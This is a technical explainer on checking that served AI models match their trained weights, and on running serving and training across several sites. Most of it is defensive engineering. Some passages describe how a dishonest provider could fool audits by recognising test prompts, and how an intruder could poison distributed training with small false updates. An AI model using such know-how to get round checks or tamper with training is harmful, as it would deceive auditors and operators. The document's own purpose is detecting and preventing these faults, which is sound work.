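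Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code on 4 September. It also rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers never reproduced the fault on that model. The fault was hard to catch because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

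### Why the tests missed them

Before the incident, Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and released them to small "canary" groups first. None of this revealed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. In the example above, a model that has written "located" can still finish the sentence correctly, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer records a success.

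User reports were also confusing because three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which looked like random variation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the rise with the load-balancing change. Engineers also often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a problem, because privacy controls limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

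Anthropic said it would develop evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, run them continuously on its production systems, and build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Testing in production probably matters most, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server could never have found the misrouting.

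### How many requests a quality test needs

Suppose a healthy server completes 80% of test tasks and a faulty one completes 40%. (These rates are invented, since Anthropic did not publish the real ones.) If a share f of requests reaches the faulty servers, the overall success rate is

0.8 × (1 − f) + 0.4 × f = 0.8 − 0.4f.

With f = 0.8%, the rate falls only from 80% to 79.68%. In a 500-question benchmark, about four questions would go to faulty servers, lowering the score by about a third of a point on average. Chance alone typically moves a score on 500 questions by about 1.8 points, so a single run would not reveal the loss.

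To compare a suspect service with a healthy one, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The results are:

| Requests in the test | Share affected | Success rate | Requests needed per group |
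|---|---|---|---|
| All Sonnet 4 traffic in early August | 0.8% | 79.68% | about 247,000 |
| All Sonnet 4 traffic in the worst hour | 16% | 73.6% | about 680 |
| Only the wrongly chosen servers | 100% | 40% | about 20 |

The number of requests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the share of requests affected. At the 0.18% peak on Amazon's cloud, the same test would have needed about 4.9 million requests per group. Sticky routing makes detection harder because 20 messages in one conversation may all reach the same server, so each test request should start a new conversation.

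Testing each group of servers separately takes far fewer requests than testing average traffic, even if the operator does not know which group is faulty. Suppose the service has 50 groups, each a different combination of server pool, chip type and configuration. With 50 tests at the 5% level, two or three would raise false alarms by chance, so the operator should tighten the level for each test to 0.1%. Each group then needs about 43 requests. The 50 groups and a healthy reference group need about 2,200 requests in total, compared with nearly half a million for a test of average traffic at 0.8%.

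Testing for a specific symptom can also work. If a fault puts Thai characters into one English answer in 1,000, and a healthy model almost never produces them, a simple program that scans 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty answer. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether the answers are good, but it works only if somebody thinks of the symptom in advance.

### Later faults, and some outside the model

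OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format, made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

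The team also found two extra newline characters in the text it sent to the model and concluded that they made no difference. To narrow the search, it removed more than 60 optional software settings and moved all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers used. A new feedback tool let engineers trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it.

Chinese providers have also had serving faults. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes garbled text, repetition and rare characters in answers from the company's GLM-5 models when many coding agents used them at once. Zhipu handles hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day, so a test on a lightly loaded server might never recreate the conditions.

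In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. This time the servers that ran the model were working correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the surrounding product:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, engineers tried to save money by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it at every later turn too, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices. They fixed this on 10 April.
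- On 16 April, the company told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and internal use. An unrelated change to the display had suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Any check that queried the model directly would have passed throughout. An operator therefore needs some tests that use the same application, instructions and conversation history as a real user.

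Public notices often reveal little about such faults. OpenAI's first update on the incident *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on 27 October, listed three affected parts of its developer interface but gave no cause. Customers need to know whether "degraded performance" means slow answers or bad ones, since the phrase can mean either.

### Weight hashes and fixed prompts

The check that takes the least work is to hash the weights each time a server loads them and compare the result with the signed list of hashes from training. Eight processes that each read one gigabyte per second can hash an 810-gigabyte model in under two minutes. A provider that converts the weights to a lower-precision format needs a separate approved hash for the converted file. This check finds damaged or substituted files, but it would have missed all the faults at Anthropic because they arose after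 loading.

A second approach is to send the same prompts to a service and to a trusted reference. Moonshot AI built its vendor verifier to do this after finding that other companies' versions of its models often performed worse than its own. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors' tool calls matched the reference only 61–72% of the time on one coarse measure. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* replays fixed conversations and checks whether the vendor's model calls a tool when the official one does, and whether the call has the right form.

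Kimi's current set of tests has six parts, each targeting particular faults. The first checks that the service enforces the right sampling settings, and a vendor must pass it before continuing. The second is a five-minute test with images of text that checks whether image input works at all, and the third uses harder images to expose preprocessing errors. The fourth uses competition mathematics problems, whose very long answers reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The last two cover tool calls and complete programming tasks.

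The whole sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. That is manageable before a launch but a lot of computing to repeat every day for every pool. A dishonest provider can also recognise fixed prompts and send them to the genuine model. Fixed prompts can miss a fault that affects only a small share of servers, for the same reason that any average score can.

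### Statistical tests from outside

A customer who has only a chat interface can still test whether two services give answers with the same probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares answers position by position. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from both services and counts how many positions hold the same token in each pair of answers. Suppose two answers from the reference agree in 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the suspect service also agree in 12, but one from each agree in only 9. The distance between the services is then

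12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

If the services were the same, the expected distance would be zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the customer shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected quantization, hidden watermarks and similar changes with a median power of 77.4%. It also usually detected a model fine-tuned for only 42 steps, but was poor at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per test. The test flagged eleven as different from the released weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag only one or two on average if all 31 served those weights. Some services' outputs were further from the real model's than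 a different model's would have been.

A statistical difference does not always mean the served model is worse. Passing the test also does not prove that every request goes to the right model, because a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect only about two answers in a sample of 250. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives a similar caution after applying the test to three unofficial resellers. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave statistically different answers from the official models on mathematics and science questions.

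Newer tests need less text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) limits each audit to a few hundred output tokens by comparing how often a model gives each possible one-token answer. The paper also considers how providers might cheat the audit, either by sending known test prompts to the real model or by imitating its answers to short questions. Auditors should therefore keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

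These tests work only with a trusted sample for comparison. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that a customer using a closed model can compare the service only with its own past answers. That comparison can reveal a change, but not whether the service matched the trained model to begin with.

### Replaying answers with the same random numbers

A checker with access to the weights can do much better by removing chance from the comparison. Most serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the largest total. A formula generates these random numbers from a "seed", so anyone with the seed can regenerate them.

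Suppose three tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and the random numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.4, so the server should return the second token. The gap is 0.3 if it returns the first token instead, and 2.0 if it returns the third. Rounding differences normally change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so large gaps point to a real fault. In the Paris example, a server at temperature zero that chose "located" would produce a gap of ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9.

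Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR and tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. On correctly configured servers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens separated 4-bit models from correct ones almost perfectly, with false alarms limited to 1%. An 8-bit KV cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method requires no extra work from the provider. The checker can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

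This method could also find rare faults with far fewer requests than a quality score would need. If 0.8% of answers come from faulty servers, checking about 370 random answers gives a 95% chance of including at least one faulty answer. Detecting it assumes that the answer is long enough and the fault is as visible as 4-bit quantization. On average, three of the answers would be faulty, but with a 1% false-alarm rate, about four healthy ones would also look suspicious. To tell them apart, the operator would have to check whether the suspicious answers came from the same pool, or test those servers again.

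Differences between machines that are working correctly can hide small faults. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several kinds of GPU and configuration as correct, they could no longer reliably tell from the standard average score that their noisiest model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. One serving program differed from the rest as much as an 8-bit cache did, so they left it out of the main comparison. The operator partly decides which differences count as harmless noise and which count as faults.

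To check the served model, an outside customer needs the weights, the sampling code and control of the seed. At temperature zero the seed is unnecessary, so open models are easy to test today. But a dishonest provider could serve the full model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

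Comparing the model's internal values needs even fewer tokens. In Activation-DiFR, the provider records a compressed version of these values, and the checker recomputes and compares them. Two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit model. However, this confirms only that the weights could have processed the text, not that the server chose the tokens correctly. It could therefore miss both errors at Anthropic, the stray characters and the dropping of the most likely token. Operators who use it should also check sampling.

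### Deterministic serving

If every healthy server returned exactly the same output for the same input, checking the served model would not require a statistical test. Deterministic training makes this kind of exact match possible for training runs, but serving is harder because the batch size constantly changes, and the order in which numbers are added can change with it. Thinking Machines solved this by writing programs that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 of its responses to the same prompt about Feynman were then identical.

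The deterministic software was slower. On one GPU with a model of 8 billion weights, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first deterministic version. A better attention program reduced this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with the standard software. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, a company that sells AI code editing, puts the overhead at about 34%. An operator could avoid most of this slowdown by running only a few servers in deterministic mode for tests, but those tests would use different programs from the ones that serve users.

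Deterministic answers match only on the same chips with the same software, so a provider that uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium cannot expect bit-for-bit identical answers across all three. As in a training replay, two identical servers can share a compiler bug and return the same wrong answer. Anthropic's faulty code gave correct results on a CPU, so comparing the servers' results with a CPU's could have exposed the bug.

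Mismatches between serving and training can change the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers often generate the answers with serving software, which rounds numbers differently from the training software, so the answers come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, this mismatch caused the rewards to collapse partway through. A standard mathematical correction prevented the collapse, and so did making the serving and training software agree bit for bit.

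### Proofs for customers who cannot see the weights

Cryptographic proofs could let a provider show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights, but they are currently far too slow for routine use. For a model with 13 billion weights, Karvonen and colleagues report 803 seconds of proving time for each pass through the model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

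Checking a random sample of requests takes less work than checking all of them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) requires the provider to prove, only for requests the auditor selects, how far a response departs from the claimed model's predictions. Rounding differences have little effect because the proof concerns the overall pattern of departures instead of exact bits. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is aimed at closed commercial models and uses proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary CPU. The proofs would show that the share of computation outside normal rounding error is below a public threshold, so a sufficiently rare fault could still pass.

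### Choosing a set of checks

The methods find different faults, and their costs range from seconds to days:

| Method | Main cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hashes | One read of the file at each load | Faults in routing, compilation or sampling |
| Fixed prompts | 240 GPU-hours for Kimi's full set | Many rare faults; a provider that recognises the prompts |
| Equality test | Under $1 per service in 2024 | Most rare faults; very small changes in number format |
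| Replay with the same seed | One pass over each sampled answer | Faults that the reference shares; small faults hidden by differences between chips |
| Internal values | Extra data from the provider, plus one pass | Sampling faults |
| Deterministic serving | About 34–62% more time | Faults that both machines share |
| Cryptographic proof | Over 13 minutes per token for a 13-billion-weight model | Errors already present in the approved model |

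An operator with its own weights should hash them at every load, send a few dozen test requests to each pool after every change, and continuously replay a small random sample of real answers. Privacy rules may limit the replays to test traffic or conversations that users have agreed to share. Each answer's record should include the server, software version, number format and sampling settings, so that engineers have somewhere to start when a check fails. Simple checks can also run inside the serving software with little slowdown. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that a validation step alongside the attention calculation reduced throughput by less than 1%.

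Customers of closed models have fewer options. They can run an equality test against earlier answers, along with a small set of their own tasks. The earlier answers are useful only if the service was working properly at the time, so customers should collect them over several days and check their quality by hand. They also need to keep the model version and settings constant, because otherwise an announced upgrade will look the same as a fault.

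## Spreading work over several sites, suppliers and kinds of chip

Spare hardware inside one cloud does not help when the whole cloud fails, so operators of important services often rent from a second one. The second cloud also brings its own software, administrators and possible errors. It is often still worthwhile for serving, because sites can answer requests separately. In training, every site changes the same model, so a mistake at one site can spread to all of them.

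### Serving from several places

Spare capacity is usually the largest cost. If N equal sites share the load and the service must survive losing one, the other N − 1 must be able to carry everything. The operator therefore needs 1/(N − 1) more capacity than the load, or 100% more with two sites, 50% with three and 33% with four. It can buy less if it decides in advance which requests to refuse in an emergency. Refusing some requests openly is better for model integrity than quietly answering all of them from a smaller model.

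Operators also need extra capacity for the first minutes after a failover. The KV caches disappear with the failed servers, so the new servers must reprocess each open conversation from the beginning before continuing it.

Some operators keep the second site on standby, while others send users to every site every day, an arrangement called active-active. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, gives the example of Form3, a payments company that runs its services on several clouds at once. Daily traffic can reveal an expired certificate, an old chat template or outdated model weights that could go unnoticed on a standby site. It does not show whether the remaining sites can absorb a failed site's load, so the operator should take one site out of service on a busy day and measure the speed and quality of the answers.

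A backup site needs the weights, the users' saved conversations and the keys to decrypt them. The weights are easy to copy in advance, but a contract or law may require user data to stay in one country. If the main cloud provider has only one region in that country, the backup has to come from another supplier there. Sites that are close together can also depend on the same power grid or be exposed to the same war, as sites in the Gulf were in March 2026.

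### What several clouds did and did not prevent

Running Claude on several clouds limited the damage from its three faults in 2025. According to Anthropic, two of them did not affect Amazon's or Google's platforms, and the third affected those platforms much less than Anthropic's own. However, the mixture of symptoms slowed diagnosis.

Anthropic uses several clouds but has still had outages. Haranas's list of the year's ten biggest outages includes several Claude outages in August 2026. A service that runs on three clouds can still fail because of a single login system, router or faulty release.

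Owning the machines does not guarantee uninterrupted service either. Kerravala describes a day in November 2026 when JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money for hours. The bank blamed a software bug in hardware systems on its own premises.

Customers can buy a developer's model through two clouds, which protects them if one cloud fails but not if the developer releases a faulty version. Another developer's model may protect them in both cases, although Claude, Grok and ChatGPT once failed on the same afternoon. Because the second model will give different answers, customers should test it on their own tasks before they need it.

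### The price of each further platform

Making rented machines usable takes work. OpenAI gets computing capacity from large clouds, data-centre landlords and other operators, and one of its job advertisements lists network integration, hardware enablement and operational readiness among the tasks. A new kind of chip adds much more work, because engineers have to write and tune separate programs for it, then show that its answers are as good as those from the other chips. Anthropic has to validate every infrastructure change on all its platforms and configurations. With three kinds of chip and five configurations on each, for instance, one change would need 15 sets of tests.

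More platforms also mean more faults, though each fault reaches fewer users. Suppose each platform has a 2% chance per month of a fault that spoils its answers. A service on one platform then has a 2% chance of giving bad answers to everyone. If it divides its traffic equally among three independent platforms, the chance that at least one is faulty rises to

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%,

but usually only a third of the traffic suffers. The average share of spoiled traffic is 2% either way.

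A test of average quality needs about nine times as many requests to detect a fault that affects a third of the traffic as one that affects all of it, so the operator should test each platform separately. Having three platforms helps once the operator has found the fault, because the operator can move users to the two working platforms while engineers repair the faulty one.

### How sites can train one model together

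In ordinary training, the replicas exchange gradients after every step. Meta's replicas do this across several buildings, but the buildings are close together and share a very fast network. Over a long-distance link, the exchange can take longer than the step itself.

Take a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. One full set of weights or gradients takes up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes = 1,120 gigabits,

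so one transfer over a 100-gigabit link takes 11.2 seconds. If a training step takes 5 seconds and every step ends with a transfer, the chips spend 69% of their time waiting. With one transfer every 500 steps, they train for 2,500 seconds and wait for 11.2, which is under 0.5% of the time. If each site first sends its own update and then waits for the combined one, the share doubles but stays below 1%.

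DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, was an early method for training language models across several sites. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. All sites start each round with the same weights, but each has its own share of the data. Each site trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimizer, such as a version of Adam, then subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get a single update covering all H steps. The system averages the sites' updates, and a second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the old weights to produce the starting weights for the next round.

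Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 0.90 at site A and 0.94 at site B. The updates are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so simple averaging would give a new weight of 0.92. The outer optimizer uses momentum, adding part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds falls a little further. In the original DiLoCo experiments, this produced much better models than simple averaging.

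Three later versions change how the sites exchange their updates:

- **Streaming DiLoCo (2025)** divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times, while training continues. With 24 fragments and one sent per step, each step in the 70-billion-weight example would send about 5.8 gigabytes, which takes half a second. Streaming DiLoCo also uses 4 bits per value, which cuts that to about an eighth of a second.
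- **Decoupled DiLoCo (2026)**, from Google, lets sites or groups of chips, called "learners", train at their own speeds. A central program called the syncer collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends back the result.
- **Factored Gossip DiLoCo (2026)** gives up exact agreement among the sites. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), this makes training more robust to communication failures, and the models learn at a rate that ranges from comparable to closely matching DiLoCo's.

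### How good the models are

Averaging the sites' results after 500 separate steps differs from taking the 500 steps together, because each site adjusts the model to suit its own data. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) says that communicating less reduces the quality of aggregation, though it also cites evidence that DiLoCo can match ordinary training with the same amount of computing.

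The best evidence for that comes from Decoupled DiLoCo. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Ordinary training without failures gave average scores of 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests. Decoupled DiLoCo, with eight learners and very frequent simulated failures, gave 69.8 and 58.6. The two methods also gave similar results with models of 2 and 9 billion weights.

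The results after further training were less even. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the ordinary model scored 21.4 and the two DiLoCo models scored 18.6 and 18.3. On school mathematics, the DiLoCo models did better, scoring 35.4 and 28.7 against the ordinary model's 23.8. Douillard and colleagues call the methods comparable overall, which is fair, but the loss of about three points on MMLU-Pro in both DiLoCo models is worth checking with repeated runs. They also cite a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues, whose own version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training.

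Llama 3 405B was 45 times as large as the largest model in these tests, so an operator planning a frontier run would have to extrapolate from them. Encouragingly, Douillard and colleagues report that DiLoCo does better relative to ordinary training as models grow.

Continuing without slow learners can also harm the model. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's TPU in one run and varied their speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time and the model scored 37.6 on image tests. When the syncer needed only one learner before continuing, useful work rose to 100% but the score fell to 25.7, a drop that an operator tracking only chip utilisation would have missed. Adding a short "grace window", in which the syncer waits for other learners as long as this does not delay training, raised the score to 37.0 without reducing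 useful work.

This experiment also suggests that one run can use more than one kind of chip. The two kinds it used came from the same company and shared a compiler, so it is weaker evidence that a run could combine Nvidia GPUs and TPUs.

### What happens when a site drops out

When a learner fails, the others continue, and the syncer gives the missing one a weight of zero. Douillard and colleagues simulated failures on far more chips than they had, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. The share of time spent on useful work was:

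| Simulated chips | One failure every | One synchronised run | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 40% | 80% |

The synchronised run in this comparison could already drop failed chips and continue on the healthy ones within tens of seconds. Without that ability, it would have done useful work only 27% of the time on 1.2 million chips.

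The assumed failure rate is high. At the failure rate in Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, each GPU would interrupt training about once every nine and a half years, and a cluster would need about 1.4 million GPUs before failures came every 3.5 minutes. The first row is therefore the most relevant to clusters that operators might build soon, and it still shows a gain of ten percentage points.

Longer absences have a clearer effect on the model. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites connected by long-distance fibre. On a very small training task, the final loss rose by 0.8%, within the margin of error, when each site missed 2% of the rounds. It rose by 2.4% when they missed 10% in short outages. When they missed about a quarter of the rounds, the loss rose by 6.7% if the outages were short and by 15.9% if they were long. The sites held different kinds of data, so a long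 absence probably made the model forget some of what it had learned from data held only at the absent site. In a single run of a language model with 70 million weights, missing 20% of the rounds raised the loss by about 2%, whether the outages were short or long.

The connection between sites can also corrupt the model without stopping it. In Reddy's simulation, sites save capacity by sending values in blocks of 32 that share one scale. An error in one value acts like a little noise, but an error in the scale changes all 32 values, perhaps enormously. When one scale bit in a million was wrong, the language model's training broke down. At that error rate, each transfer for a 70-billion-weight model would contain about 17,500 wrong scale bits. Reddy concludes that the receiver should check each frame of data and drop any that fails, because training tolerates a missing frame better than a badly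 wrong one.

Rounding causes a slower problem. If the hub sends the sites a 4-bit version of each update but applies the full version to its own copy, the copies drift apart. In Reddy's small task, this raised the loss by 1.8% after 40 rounds and by 86% after 640. The hub can prevent the drift without added overhead by rounding each update first and applying the same rounded version that it sends. With this change, the increase in loss after 640 rounds disappeared.

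### A bad update from one site

In the Llama 3 run, averaging divided one replica's error by 128. With four sites, it divides the error only by four. Suppose three sites report updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one weight, and a fault or an intruder makes the fourth report 50. The mean is

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 50) / 4 = 13.25.

Unlike Adam, DiLoCo's usual outer optimizer does not limit the effect of one very large value. It uses the full 13.25, and momentum applies part of it again in later rounds.

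The median of the four updates is 1.05, halfway between the two middle values. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 1.05. These methods, called robust averaging, work well if most sites are healthy and send similar updates. They fail if two of the four sites report 50, because the median of 0.9, 1.0, 50 and 50 is 25.5. A careful intruder could also send false updates within the normal range. A false report of 1.1 would move the median from 1.0 to 1.05, and repeating this every round could gradually push the model in a chosen direction.

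Robust averaging can also discard differences between honest sites. Suppose only one of four sites has Thai text, and a certain weight matters only for Thai. The sites' updates to that weight might be 0, 0, 0 and 1. With the mean, 0.25, the model learns a little Thai in each round, but with the median, 0, it never learns any. The same could happen to an expert that mostly handles one site's data. Mixing the data evenly among the sites would reduce the problem, but sometimes the law or the size of the data set prevents that.

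The published algorithm for Decoupled DiLoCo combines updates from all the learners that report and has no step for rejecting a suspicious one. It averages the length and the direction of the updates separately, which makes training more stable, but in the one-weight example the average length is still 13.25. It also trusts what the learners report about themselves. A learner's influence is

tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken),

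so a learner that reports ten times too many tokens gets 100 times its proper influence. If the other seven learners report correctly, the faulty one would account for about 93% of the combined update. The syncer should compare each count with the amount of data that the learner could have processed in the time.

Infrequent exchange leaves time for better checks. If a round takes 42 minutes, a one-minute inspection lengthens it by only 2.4%, and the inspection can run in the background. The hub could check that all values are finite, compare the size of each update with that site's earlier ones, and test the combined model with and without each site's contribution. If the test includes Thai, it can distinguish the useful Thai update from a harmful one. The hub should hold a suspicious update while a second site with the same kind of chip replays some of the steps. Decoupled DiLoCo records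 the order of messages between its parts so that engineers can replay a run exactly, even though the learners work at different speeds.

These checks matter even more when the participants do not know one another. Douillard and colleagues cite Covenant-72B, a 2026 project to train a 72-billion-weight model over the internet with "trustless peers". An operator that owns all its sites faces less risk of deliberate cheating, but its chips can still miscalculate.

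The syncer is also a new single point of failure. It runs on ordinary CPUs, which Google considers very stable, and it is split into as many parts as there are learners. But every learner replaces its own weights with what the syncer sends, so anyone who controls the syncer also controls the model. The syncer's code, access rights and checkpoints need at least as much protection as the scheduler's.

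### The case for concentration

Spreading a training run over more sites protects it against stoppages but can make tampering more likely, because each site adds doors, administrators and signing keys to guard. If each site has a 1% chance per year that an intruder changes its work unnoticed, the chance of this happening at one or more of eight independent sites is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. An intruder at one site would reach only about an eighth of the users if the sites were serving a model, but could affect the whole model if they were training it without good screening.

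Uniform hardware makes errors easier to find, because healthy chips of the same type can produce identical bits. With two types of chip, small errors can be mistaken for normal differences between their results. Learners that train separately also hold different weights most of the time, so comparing hashes of those weights doesn't reveal errors during that time. However, chips of the same type can all share one design defect or compiler bug.

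A single system that can reach every job also makes it easier to stop them quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents this kind of control as one of a set of safeguards that run from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which tracks every job that generates model output in the company's research infrastructure, including output for training and evaluation. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other parts of its infrastructure fail. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop producing output.

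By design, that last choice turns a hidden loss of control into a visible stoppage. It also means an outage of Control Room can interrupt all the research that depends on it. A company that rents from many suppliers can build such a system too, but it has to install the system at each site and test it there, both with and without a connection to headquarters.

### What regulators ask of critical suppliers

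Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating shared clouds as a common risk. The UK Treasury found that more than 65% of British organisations rely on the same four cloud companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It allows EU regulators to identify suppliers on which the financial system depends and to examine their governance, risk management and resilience (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Insurance Journal, *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry*, 2025).

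The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". It has covered Microsoft, Google, AWS and Oracle since 13 July 2026, and the Treasury named five more suppliers in November. The Bank of England's *SS6/24* (2024), a statement issued with two other regulators, sets out eight sets of duties for suppliers: governance, risk management, supply chains, technology and cyber resilience, changes to systems, mapping, incidents and the end of a service. It also requires them to assess themselves and rehearse serious failures.

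Several of these duties would help an AI developer. A supplier that has mapped its own dependencies may find links that its customers cannot see, and one that controls changes properly might catch a faulty compiler before it reaches every server. But the UK regime covers only those of a supplier's services whose failure could threaten the financial system. Banks also remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine suppliers named so far.

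The stated aim of both regimes is to make services resilient. Neither specifically requires anyone to show that a served model is the one its makers trained and tested. The nearest UK provision applies to financial firms. *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents* defines an incident to include events that affect the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of a customer's data. A corrupted model that altered a customer's records could therefore count as an incident, but it is much less clear whether a model that only gave worse advice would.

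The EU's AI Act, a separate law, is more relevant. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against attempts to manipulate their training data or the pre-trained components used in training. However, this duty falls on the makers of those systems, and does not require a cloud company to prove that its chips calculated correctly or that its servers loaded the right weights.

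### Choosing how far to spread

A second platform is worth its price if

hours of outage avoided per year × cost per hour > yearly cost of the platform.

Haranas cites a survey by the monitoring company New Relic that puts the average cost of a serious business outage at $1.85 million per hour. At that rate, a business could justify a $5 million platform if it prevented about three hours of outage a year. At $10,000 an hour, it would have to prevent 500 hours, so the business would do better to accept an occasional outage. The yearly cost should include spare capacity, engineers and separate quality tests, and the estimate of hours avoided should come from failover tests, not the supplier's advertised uptime.

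Reasonable starting points for different operators are:

| Operator | Serving | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a model developer | The same model through two clouds; a second model only after tests on the customer's own tasks | None |
| Developer with up to a few hundred GPUs | One cloud, in two regions if outages are expensive | One site, with recent signed checkpoints at another supplier |
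| Developer with expensive outages | Two suppliers in daily use, at first with the same kind of chip | One site, with a rehearsed restart at the second supplier |
| Developer whose training run does not fit at one site | Several suppliers, with separate tests for each kind of chip | Low-communication training, with checks on every site's updates |

Copying the checkpoint comes first because storage is cheap compared with idle chips. A second cloud with the same chips comes next, since most of the software can stay the same. A second kind of chip protects against defects in the first, and sometimes against a shortage or a licence problem, but it needs the most engineering and testing.

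The choice of backup platforms can depend on how much harm wrong answers would do. A film recommendation chatbot that gives slightly worse answers for an hour after a failover does little harm. A model that checks drug doses should move only to a platform that has passed the same tests as the first, and should stop answering if none is available. Its operator may be better off with two platforms that it tests thoroughly than with four that it lacks the resources to test.
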